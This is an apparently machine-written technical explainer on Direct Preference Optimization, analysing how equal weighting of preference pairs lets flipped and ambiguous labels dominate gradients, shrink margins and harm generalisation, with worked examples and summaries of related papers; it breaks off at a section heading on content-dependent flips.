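# Equal weighting of preference pairs in DPO, and how noisy or ambiguous labels can harm generalisation

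## How DPO learns from preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to human preferences using a stored set of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO turns the comparisons into an ordinary classification problem, so it needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. Dozens of variants followed, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) groups them by the part of the method they change.

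Plain DPO averages its loss over all preference pairs, giving each the same weight. But some pairs have the worse response marked as preferred, and in others careful readers would disagree about which response is better. How much these pairs harm the trained model, especially on prompts outside its training data, depends on how each pair affects the model during training.

### From a comparison to a label

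MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response takes 356 words to go through the factors a buyer might consider, and the other takes 53 words to say that it depends on the recipient's taste. Four annotators judged each comparison, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes their disagreement on this one to the length of the answers.

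Training uses only part of the record, a preference pair made up of the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. If only one annotator had seen the necklace question, the dataset would contain one label and no evidence of the disagreement.

In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers sample two responses from a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and a labeller picks one. Many developers instead reuse a public dataset, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection of 170,000 dialogues, each of which ends with two responses and a preference label. The labeller can also be a program. Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to choose between continuations of film reviews, and other developers use a language model to judge responses against a written rubric.

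Few preference datasets have several judges per pair. MultiPref is one, and HelpSteer2 is another, with three to five annotators scoring each response from 1 to 5. Both at first published only combined judgments, and Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the vast majority of datasets either rely on a single rater or publish only the aggregate, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that datasets with each annotator's label are still scarce.

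### The loss

To learn from such labels, DPO needs an assumption about how they arise. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

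Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, some labels will therefore go against the higher-scoring response, including roughly one in four when the difference is 1.

The scores are unknown. Reinforcement learning from human feedback estimates them with the reward model, and then looks for the language model π that earns the highest average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model, π_ref, is the frozen copy of the language model from before preference training, and a constant β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution: the best π multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results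 so that they sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues solved that equation for the score:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from that of another. What remains of the score difference is the margin:

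m = β { log [π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] }

The margin compares how much log-probability the two responses have gained since training began. It is positive when the chosen response has gained more, that is, when the model agrees with the label. DPO puts the margin in the place of the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises the average negative log-probability of the labels over all N pairs:

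Loss = −(1/N) Σ log σ(m)

Plain DPO averages the loss over all N preference pairs, so every pair has the same loss weight, 1/N up to a common scale.

Before the first update, the model and its reference are normally identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of a chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15. Changes this large are easy to reach in long responses because log-probabilities add up over words. With β at 0.1, the margin is 2, the model gives the label a probability of 88%, and the pair's loss falls to 0.13. With β at 0.01, the same changes give a margin of only 0.2 and a loss of 0.60. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from the reference before the loss on a pair becomes small.

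Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the margin that perfect training would reach if the data recorded the true share α of people who prefer the chosen response. The margin would be log(α / (1 − α)), which is 1.1 when three in four people prefer the chosen response, 0 when people are evenly split, and has no finite value when everyone prefers it. A single label looks the same in the data as unanimous agreement, and Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two. When a pair appears once with one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the margin is limited only by the effect of other pairs on the same parameters or by the end of training.

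### Equal loss weights and unequal influence

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps along the negative gradient of the loss. For one pair that step is proportional to

β σ(−m) × [∇ log π(chosen|x) − ∇ log π(rejected|x)]

The bracket sets the direction: it raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, β σ(−m), is the gradient coefficient, the strength with which the pair pushes at that moment. At a margin of 0 it equals half of β. If the model already agrees with the label and the margin is 2, it has dropped to 0.12 β, and if the model disagrees by the same amount, at a margin of −2, it is 0.88 β. The second pair pushes about seven times as hard as the first, although both have the same loss weight. (The length of the bracket also differs from pair to pair, so even equal coefficients would not make the steps equal.)

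Rafailov and colleagues included this coefficient deliberately. They annotate it as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong" and report that a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate. The weighting makes sense when labels are correct, because the model has most to learn from the pairs it gets most wrong. But the coefficient depends only on the margin, which measures how much the model disagrees with the label, whether or not the label is right. A mislabelled pair that the model ranks correctly can therefore also get a high weight.

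The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two responses' gains in log-probability, so it can decrease even when both responses become less likely, provided that the rejected one's probability falls faster. Several groups have observed this in DPO training, as Chen and colleagues point out. The lost probability must then go to other text, which no annotator has compared.

### Four things called noise

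Research on DPO uses "noise" for several defects in preference data that need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a hundred more people labelling the same pair.

A flipped label marks the worse response as the better one. This can happen when an annotator clicks carelessly or the two responses are swapped during processing. If such errors are rare and independent, most of a hundred more labels for the same pair would be correct, and the best fix is to reverse the flipped label. The share of flipped labels in a dataset is its flip rate, ε. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability between 0 and 1, the probability that its label matches the true preference. Plain DPO is the case where every reliability is 1, whereas a flipped label has a reliability of 0.

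Competent judges would split nearly evenly on an ambiguous pair, so neither label is a mistake. The one recorded label is close to a coin toss, often because the interface made the annotator choose. Luo and colleagues give such ties a reliability of one half, which means the label carries no information. The Bradley-Terry model can represent the pair as two responses with equal scores. Unlike flipped labels, ambiguity is therefore compatible with DPO's assumptions. It causes trouble because the pair has only one label, and it would take many to show the even split.

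*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied, but uses "tie" more broadly, to include pairs on which the current model's margin gives too little evidence either way. That condition depends on the model, and early in training it holds for almost every pair. A pair that a given model fails to order as labelled, whether or not the label is right, is better called difficult, because further training can change how the model orders the pair without changing the judges' opinions.

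Systematic disagreement between groups can look like ambiguity when their labels are combined. Suppose that 60% of annotators consistently want short answers and 40% consistently want long ones. A hundred labels on the necklace question would split 60 to 40, yet each annotator would give the same answer if asked again, and anyone who knew the annotator's group could predict it. DPO fits one score for everyone, and Liu and colleagues note that this tends to pull the model toward the majority's taste at the expense of the minority. Detecting such a split requires data in which identifiable groups judged the same items. MultiPref provides this, with two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelling each pair. However, *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts on an item disagreed with each other about half the time, so group membership cannot account for all the disagreement. PRISM, another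 preference dataset, does not allow the comparison because each conversation has only one participant.

Finally, both responses can be poor. If two answers to an arithmetic question are wrong but one is neatly laid out, all hundred judges might prefer the neat one, and the label would be correct. DPO would still raise the probability of a wrong answer, because a comparison doesn't show how good the better response is. Cho and colleagues count pairs of similarly bad responses as ties, but one poor response can be clearly better than another. Correcting the label can't help then, because the problem is in the responses. fDPO, a method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, drops a pair when the model's own answer to the prompt earns a higher reward score than the chosen response.

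### Two ways to measure the result

Researchers evaluate the trained model on data held out from training, mostly with two measures. The same model can score well on one and poorly on the other.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model's margin is positive. It is easy to compute because the responses and labels already exist. It counts only the sign of the margin, so a pair whose margin has shrunk from 2 to 0.2 still counts as a success. Errors in the held-out labels also affect the score. If a tenth of the labels are flipped, a model that orders every pair correctly scores 90%. Chen and colleagues call this measure reward accuracy and distinguish it from ranking accuracy, which measures how often the model makes the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. The two can differ when the reference model strongly favoured the rejected response.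 Training may narrow that gap, which makes the margin positive, but still leave the rejected response more probable.

Win rate is the share of held-out prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both the judge and the baseline. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as judge, it won about 61% of comparisons with summaries written by people. On news articles, which were absent from its preference data, it won 36%. Part of that drop may come from the baseline, since different people wrote the news summaries and a competing model trained with reinforcement learning won only 26% there. Win rate also depends on the judge's instructions. When the two models were compared directly, human judges preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4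 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise.

A model can improve on one measure and not the other because pairwise accuracy is measured on responses that someone else wrote, and win rate on responses the model generates itself. A model could become very good at classifying other people's answers while its own writing got worse, for instance because training shifted probability from both responses in the training pairs to worse text. Chen and colleagues tracked both measures during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model from 2023. Early in training, pairwise accuracy and win rate rose together. As the parameters moved further from the reference model, win rate fell, even though accuracy and the loss on test data were still improving. They measured win rate on prompts from the training set, so unfamiliar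 prompts did not cause the decline.

Luo and colleagues found the same conflict in October 2026 on prompts outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. To measure win rates, they used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to compare the results with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. When they flipped 30% of the training labels at random, plain DPO's pairwise accuracy fell only from 66.7% to 65.3%, but its win rate fell from 50.0% to 34.5%. Conservative DPO, a variant that treats each label as slightly uncertain, had the highest accuracy of the five methods at that flip rate (66.9%) and the lowest win rate (29.9%). Luo and colleagues' own method, which lowers the weight of pairs whose labels the model contradicts, reached a win rate of 55.1% with an accuracy of 61.2%. The experiment covers only one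 small model and one dataset, but anyone judging it by pairwise accuracy alone would have concluded that the flipped labels did almost no damage and chosen the method with the lowest win rate.

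## How wrong and ambiguous labels distort the gradient

At the start of DPO training, a flipped label has no more influence than any other. Its share of the gradient grows as the model learns, because the gradient coefficient, β σ(−m), shrinks for pairs that the model already ranks as labelled. Labels on ambiguous pairs push the model in a nearly random direction, and the loss does not limit how firmly the model can fit them.

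### Ten flipped labels among a hundred pairs

If 10 of 100 preference pairs have flipped labels, they make up 10% of the sum of the gradient coefficients before the first update. Every margin is 0 at that point, so each pair's coefficient is 0.5, ignoring the factor β that all pairs share. The coefficients add up to 50, and the flipped pairs contribute 5.

Now suppose the model learns to favour the better response equally well on all 100 pairs. The margin rises to 3 on the 90 clean pairs, but it is −3 on the 10 flipped pairs because their labels name the worse response. Each clean pair now has a coefficient of about 0.047, and each flipped pair about 0.953. Together, the clean pairs supply 4.3 and the flipped pairs 9.5, or about 69% of the total.

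| Margin on clean pairs (flipped pairs have the negative) | Coefficient of a clean pair | Coefficient of a flipped pair | Share of the total from the 10 flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 86% |

The ratio of the flipped pairs' total gradient weight to the clean pairs' is ε/(1 − ε) × exp(m), where ε is the flip rate and m is the margin. The flipped pairs therefore outweigh the clean ones once the margin passes log[(1 − ε)/ε]. This threshold is 4.6 at a flip rate of 1%, 2.2 at 10% and 0.85 at 30%, so cleaner data delays the crossover but doesn't remove it.

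Most of the change comes from the clean pairs. A coefficient cannot exceed 1, so a flipped pair's coefficient can at most double from its initial value, while a clean pair's has fallen by nine tenths at a margin of 3. The sum of the coefficients has fallen from 50 to about 14. Flipped labels therefore dominate the updates late in training, but those updates are much weaker than the early ones, unless the directions of the early ones largely cancelled.

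### Whether the pushes cancel or add up

These totals add up strengths without accounting for direction, but how much the flipped pairs move the model depends on how their gradients align with those of the other pairs.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which a response's gain in log-probability is linear in a fixed set of features, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Let δ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and v the parameters. The margin m is β times the inner product of v and δ. A gradient step on the pair moves v along δ by an amount proportional to σ(−m), so it changes the margin of another pair in proportion to the inner product of their δ vectors. Flipping a label reverses the sign of δ.

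If all 100 pairs in the example involve the same feature, such as accuracy, the flipped pairs push directly against the clean ones. The net push at the start is 45 − 5 = 40, compared with 50 for clean data. The net push falls to zero at a margin of 2.2, where the clean and flipped pairs each contribute 9, so the model stops there instead of reaching 3. It still orders the clean pairs correctly.

If each flipped pair instead has features that no other pair shares, its δ is orthogonal to all the others. The clean pairs are then unaffected, and the model can learn each wrong label as a separate exception. The damage is limited to prompts and responses that resemble the flipped pair.

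Label errors do the most harm when they share a cause. Suppose that hurried annotators chose the more confident answer in all ten flipped pairs, and that confidence played no part in the clean ones. The pushes from the flipped pairs then add up to 9.5 in one direction, and the model learns to sound confident. If the ten errors pointed in unrelated directions instead, their combined push would be only √10 × 0.953, or about 3.0, which is less than the 4.3 from 90 clean pairs that all point the same way. In both cases, the flipped pairs supply 69% of the sum of the coefficients.

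The gradients also differ in size. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so an already unlikely response can receive a larger update. The paper warns that rejected responses may keep losing probability in this way, and in a pair with a flipped label, the rejected response is the better one.

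An experiment with a small model is consistent with the idea that flipped and clean labels partly cancel early in training. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% or 30% of the pairs. During a single pass through the data, the models with more flipped pairs moved away from the reference model more slowly and received lower rewards from a sentiment classifier. If the labels cancelled along a single shared feature, the initial push would fall to 80% of its clean value at a flip rate of 10%, and to 40% at 30%. The slowdown is in the predicted direction, but we can't tell from it how much of the later loss in reward came from the growing share of flipped pairs.

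### How many ambiguous pairs it takes to learn something

With ambiguous pairs there is often no error to correct, so the useful question is how much a label reveals. Let p be the probability that a label names the response that most competent judges would prefer. At a margin of 0 the pair pushes with a strength of 0.5, toward that response with probability p and away from it with probability 1 − p. The expected push is

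0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5

and its variance is 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

Now take n pairs that compare the same features and have independent labels. The expected total push is n(p − 0.5), and its standard deviation is the square root of n p(1 − p). Signal and noise are equal when

n = p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

At p = 0.95 this gives 0.23, so a single label carries more signal than noise. At p = 0.75 it takes 3 pairs, at p = 0.6 it takes 24, and at p = 0.55 it takes 99. At p = 0.5 no number is enough, because the labels carry no signal. Even with 24 pairs at p = 0.6, the wrong labels will outnumber the right ones about 11% of the time.

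Whether a dataset contains enough similar pairs to offset label noise depends on the feature. Thousands of pairs may compare a long answer with a short one, so a model can learn even a slight general preference about length from noisy labels. But only one pair may cover how to explain a particular medical result. Ambiguous labels should therefore do the most harm on rare subjects and subtle qualities, where few other labels can offset their noise.

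Ambiguous pairs also keep their influence for longer than clear ones. If the model has no reason to favour either response, the margin stays near 0 and the coefficient near 0.5, about ten times that of a clean pair at a margin of 3. Suppose 20 of the 90 clean pairs in the earlier example are replaced with ambiguous pairs whose labels carry no information and whose margins are still 0. The remaining 70 clean pairs then supply 15% of the sum of the coefficients, the 10 flipped pairs 42% and the 20 ambiguous pairs 44%.

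A training method could ignore pairs whose labels are effectively random if it had a way to identify them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that uses a separate flip probability for each pair. A pair with a flip probability of 0.5 gets a gradient weight of zero, and above 0.5 the gradient can reverse direction. Plain DPO has no such estimate, so at the start of training it gives a randomly labelled pair the same gradient coefficient as a pair with a unanimous label.

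### Why one label sets no limit on the margin

The expected push on a coin-toss pair is zero only before anyone records the label. Afterwards the dataset contains one fixed answer, and every pass through the data pushes the margin m in the same direction. Since the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, no finite margin minimises this pair's loss. If the dataset contained both labels in equal numbers, their combined push would be 0.5 σ(−m) − 0.5 σ(m), which has the opposite sign to m and would therefore keep returning the margin to 0.

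Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues turned this into a general criticism of DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first posted in October 2023). If every judge prefers response A to response B, the difference between the two responses' scores has to be infinite. The best language model under DPO's assumptions then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty that should keep the model close to its reference no longer works.

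Small samples of judges are often unanimous, even though judges as a whole seldom are. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer, which three independent labels would all favour 51% of the time. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback suffers less from this problem, because developers regularise the separate reward model and its scores stay finite. DPO loses that protection because it skips the reward model.

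Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In terms of the DPO margin, and up to a constant factor, the loss on a pair is

(m − 1/2)²

The loss is lowest when the margin, scaled by β, is one half, and the gradient pulls back any pair that overshoots. With β at 0.1, the chosen response should gain 5 more in log-probability than the rejected one. With β at 1, the target falls to 0.5, so a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the reference.

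Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, where judges always prefer the first. DPO gives the first response a probability of 100% at every value of β. IPO gives it 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1, and 99.3% at β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO experiments, so IPO does limit the probability, but the limit may be loose. They also trained a three-parameter model for 18,000 steps on three comparisons among three responses, and DPO again put all the probability on the winner for every β they tried. They left training a language model to future work.

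IPO limits how far one label can move the model, but it doesn't detect bad labels. It gives a label decided by coin toss the same target of one half as a unanimous judgment. Flipped pairs can still dominate the gradient, because a clean pair stops contributing once it reaches the target, while a flipped pair that the model orders correctly is still far from it. Later results are mixed on whether IPO is a general safeguard. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trained language models to match the scores of explicit reward models, which DPO had removed. This performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data, and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

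In practice, DPO margins stay finite, partly because training ends. A margin also grows much more slowly as it gets larger. For an isolated pair with a fixed gradient direction, the time to reach a margin m is proportional to m + exp(m) − 1, so reaching a margin of 4 takes about 21 times as long as reaching 1. Stopping after one or a few passes through the data therefore rules out the extreme solutions that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe, and they mention early stopping as a partial defence.

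In *SynPO* (2025), a DPO model that wrote detailed video captions first overtook the supervised model it started from, then fell below it with further training. This result supports stopping early, though it comes from a different field. *SynPO* attributes the decline to weakened language ability rather than wrong labels, so early stopping may help for reasons unrelated to noise.

Shared parameters are the other limit. A model can't raise the margin of one coin-toss pair without changing its behaviour on pairs with similar features, and if those pairs have opposite labels, their gradients oppose the change. This limit holds as long as the model relies on broad features such as length or tone. A large model can also pick out details that occur in only one pair, such as an unusual phrase in the chosen response. In the linear case, if no pair's δ is a linear combination of the others, some setting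 of the parameters fits every label, including the random ones, and all the margins can keep growing together. Language models have billions of parameters and preference datasets often have only tens of thousands of pairs, so the models have the capacity to memorise the labels. How much of that capacity a short training run uses has to be measured.

### Gradient measurements on Pythia-2.8B

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *wDPO*, measured how unevenly pairs contribute during a training run, to motivate a method that limits the influence of high-loss pairs. A later version of the paper calls this method CompassDPO. The model was Pythia-2.8B, and their main dataset was PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs on safety. For this measurement, they trained with plain DPO for three epochs.

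At each step they computed the squared length of the gradient for every pair in the batch, which they call gradient energy. They then tracked the share of this energy that came from the top 30% of pairs, along with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squared shares, so it equals 1/B when B pairs contribute equally and approaches 1 as a single pair comes to supply nearly all the energy.

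The top group's share fell early in training, then rose along with the index until fewer than 30% of the pairs accounted for more than half of the energy. According to Liu, Ma and colleagues, the share rose because, much as in the 100-pair example, the model fits most of the consistent pairs, whose gradients shrink, and is left with a minority whose margins stay negative or close to zero. Over the same period, validation margin and preference accuracy stagnated or got worse.

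Squaring exaggerates the imbalance. If the gradients differ only in their coefficients, the ten flipped pairs in the example supply 69% of the summed coefficients at a margin of 3, but 98% of the energy. The top 30 pairs would supply about half of the energy at margins of only 0.8 and −0.8. Fairly small margins could therefore produce the kind of concentration seen on Pythia, and some of that concentration may come from differences in gradient length unrelated to the labels. Energy also does not account for direction, so two large gradients that cancel each other both count in full.

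The link between concentrated gradient energy and the validation results is a correlation. A second and third pass over the same data can cause overfitting even when every label is right, and gradient energy would become more concentrated in that case too. In the run with the proposed method, gradient energy was more evenly distributed and the validation margin was steadier, but that run lasted one epoch instead of three and changed both the direction and the size of some updates, so it can't isolate the effect of concentration.

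Liu, Ma and colleagues also report that, in a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, plain DPO tended to do worse as the batch size grew. They suggest that larger batches are more likely to mix pairs with very different margins and losses. But averaging over more labels should reduce random noise, so the result is surprising if ambiguous labels are the main problem. Larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch, which could explain the decline on its own.

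A correctly labelled pair can also have a high loss. Suppose the ten flipped pairs in the example were instead correctly labelled pairs that the model still orders wrongly at a margin of −3, perhaps because the better answer depends on a subtle fact. Every coefficient and every share would stay the same, but the pairs that dominate the gradient would now be the ones the model could learn most from. One of the tests on Llama-3.2-3B suggests that real data contains such pairs. When Liu, Ma and colleagues removed the high-loss pairs from each batch instead of limiting their influence, a few safety scores improved slightly. But the model did worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and on MT-Bench, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and it refused more harmless requests.

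## What statistical theory says about equal weighting

Giving every preference pair the same weight is statistically the best choice if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the language model can represent the true margins. DPO is then maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. With enough independent labels, no other fixed weighting of the same pairs estimates the margins more precisely.

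### The case for equal weights

Suppose a share p of judges prefer response A to response B, and the model currently has a margin of m in favour of A. Averaged over many labels, the pair pushes the model toward A with a strength of

β [p − σ(m)]

This push is zero when the model's probability, σ(m), equals the share p. The minority labels therefore stop the margin from growing past its true value, and removing them would make the model overconfident.

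Ambiguous pairs are informative too. Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how precisely they can estimate a margin from one label. For the logistic function it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, and falls to 0.19 at p = 0.75 and 0.05 at p = 0.95.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a coin-toss pair gives no signal at the start of training. The early signal, p − 0.5, measures how clearly a label shows which way to move from a margin of 0, while Fisher information measures how well labels distinguish between margins close to the true one. When the margin rises from 0 to 1, the probability that a judge prefers A rises from 50% to 73%, and it takes about 5 labels for the random variation in their average to fall to the size of that difference. When the margin rises from 3 to 4, the probability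 rises only from 95% to 98%, so it takes about 52 labels.

Pairs on which judges split evenly are especially useful for showing that a feature doesn't matter. Suppose that judges care about accuracy and not about length. In 90 pairs, one response is clearly more accurate (a true margin of 3), and the responses also differ by one unit of length, in either direction. In another 90 pairs, the responses are equally accurate and differ only in length, so judges split evenly. These ambiguous pairs provide 22.5 units of information about the effect of length, and the clear pairs only 4.1. The standard error of the length effect is 0.19 with all 180 pairs. Without the ambiguous pairs it is 0.50, and the model could easily learn to favour long answers by chance. But halving the weight of the ambiguous pairs raises the error only to 0.20. The theory therefore gives a good reason to keep ambiguous pairs,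 but only a weak reason not to reduce their weight moderately.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues show that correcting for label noise can increase error when the labels are clean. They generated 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons at a time from a linear model with 10 or 50 features and known parameters. They measured relative error, which is the distance between the estimated and true parameters divided by the length of the true parameter vector. With no flipped labels, plain DPO had a relative error of 0.162. All seven alternatives did worse, even though their settings could be tuned on clean validation data. Luo and colleagues' own method came closest, at 0.178. The worst method, at 0.722, drops the comparisons whose labels are least likely under the model. In clean data, these are mostly minority labels, which would otherwise have kept the margins from growing too large.

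The maximum-likelihood argument needs many labels for each parameter, so it does not apply when each pair has one label and the model can memorise it, the situation Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) add in *Provably Robust DPO* that DPO is not strictly a maximum likelihood estimate of the best model, because the responses come from the starting model. The estimate is therefore most reliable for the kind of text the starting model already writes.

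### Random flips shrink the margins

If each label flips with probability ε, whatever the pair contains, the probability of seeing a label for A changes from p to

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With unlimited data, DPO would fit this probability instead of the true one. At a flip rate of 20%, the results are as follows.

| Judges who prefer A | True margin | Labels for A after flips | Fitted margin |
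|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the response that most judges prefer still gets most of the labels, so the ranking doesn't change. The margin does shrink, and it cannot exceed log[(1 − ε)/ε] however strong the preference is. At a flip rate of 20%, this limit is 1.39. Flipped pairs begin to outweigh clean ones in the gradient at the same margin.

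This shrinking leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged but affects what the model writes. At β = 0.1, a true margin of 2.94 means the better response should gain 29 more in log-probability than the worse one, but with flips it gains only 12 more. The model therefore stays closer to its reference than the judges' preferences warrant. This may partly explain why random flips cut the win rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B so sharply but barely changed its pairwise accuracy.

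Lowering β would let the model move further but could not fully undo the effect, because strong preferences shrink more than weak ones. In the table, the margin shrinks to about 60% of its original size when judges split 60 to 40, and to about 30% when they split 99 to 1.

Random flips can also damage the ordering, but only when there is too little data or the model cannot represent the true preferences. Flips that depend on the pair's content can damage it even when neither problem is present.

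### How many more pairs noisy labels require

Random flips at rate ε multiply a label's expected push at the start of training by 1 − 2ε, while the random variation between labels stays about the same or grows slightly. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6.3 times at 30%, and 25 times at 40%. The exact figure can be a little higher. For example, a flip rate of 30% reduces a 75% majority to 60%, which raises the number of pairs needed for the signal to match the noise from 3 to 24, an eightfold increase.

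The same factor appears in a theorem about plain DPO. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies a model that chooses between two single-token responses, which are the same for every prompt. One token is right for half of the prompts and the other token for the rest. The model represents each prompt as an embedding, the vector in its last hidden layer, and the proof follows how training changes the final layer, which turns embeddings into token probabilities. For each half of the prompts, the embeddings cluster around an average direction. Im and Li describe them with the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, and γ measures how tightly they cluster.

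The first gradient step points along the difference between two averages: the mean embedding of the prompts labelled for one token, and that of the prompts labelled for the other. Random flips mix the two groups. This shortens the difference by a factor of 1 − 2ε, but does not turn it in any particular direction. With N samples, the sampling error in the averages is of the order of √(log N / N), and flips do not reduce it. The model learns the right direction as long as the shortened difference stands out from that error, which is the case when

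ε ≤ 1/2 − C × [(2 + γ)/γ] × √(log N / N)

where C depends on how far apart the two average directions are. If so, the share of new prompts that the model gets wrong is, with high probability, at most a constant times exp[−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))], where d is the number of dimensions. The flip rate is absent from this second formula. Up to the limit, flips don't weaken the guarantee at all, and the number of samples needed to stay within the limit grows at least as fast as 1/[γ²(1 − 2ε)²]. As the flip rate approaches one half, the expected error rises toward 50% along a nearly straight line.

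Im and Li also model ambiguity by dividing all true score differences by a number ω before drawing the labels. A large ω makes every label closer to random. They convert each ω into an equivalent flip rate, and the same results hold with small adjustments.

The theorem applies only to short training runs, in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value and the boundary between the two groups hardly rotates. Im and Li chose this regime because developers often stop fine-tuning early to avoid overfitting. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the late phase of training, when flipped labels can dominate the gradient. All prompts also share the same two responses, so the gradients from clean and flipped labels lie along shared directions and largely cancel.

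The theorem's numerical conditions are also far from practice. The formal statement requires the two average directions to be at least 157 degrees apart and C to be at least 400, so even clean labels would need more than ten million samples. To support their assumptions, Im and Li measured embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B on short statements that express a trait or its opposite. The embeddings have nearly equal lengths, about 140, and cluster tightly around their group's average. But the two groups' averages are only 18 apart, even for the better separated of the two traits they examined. If both measurements use the same scale, that is an angle of about 8 degrees. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the required data grows with the flip rate than as a guarantee for any real dataset.

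Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor for the size of the margins. Their model's log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. With d parameters and n pairs, and when the pairs vary along every feature, the distance between the estimated and the true parameters is at most of the order of

1/[sβ(1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n)

Here s is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the model could assign to a pair in the data. If margins can reach 4, s is 0.018, and the bound is 14 times weaker than for margins near 0. For neural networks, the bound has an additional term that more data does not eliminate.

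This bound holds for robust DPO (rDPO), a global correction that uses a known flip rate to cancel the average effect of flips. It covers plain DPO only when all labels are clean. No bound of this kind could hold for plain DPO with random flips, because more data only brings its margins closer to the shrunken values. To extend the bound to the quality of the model's responses, Chowdhury and colleagues must also assume that responses from the starting model vary along every feature. Neither this result nor Im and Li's theorem applies directly to unfamiliar kinds of prompts, since both assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training data.

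In their simulations, Luo and colleagues separated errors in the scale of the estimated parameters from errors in their direction. The direction determines how the model orders responses, so they also measured the angle between the estimated and true parameters. Averaged over random flip rates of 10% to 40%, plain DPO's angle error was 0.383 radians (22 degrees), compared with 0.150 radians when it was trained on correct labels. With the normally distributed features they used, these errors put about 12% and 5% of new pairs in the wrong order, respectively. Random flips do not bias the direction in this design, so the extra error comes from limited data. None of the corrections reduced the angle error much, and it stayed between 0.374 and 0.391 radians. They did restore the scale, with rDPO cutting the relative error from 0.632 to 0.406 and the method of Luo and colleagues cutting it to 0.381.

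### Flips that depend on content

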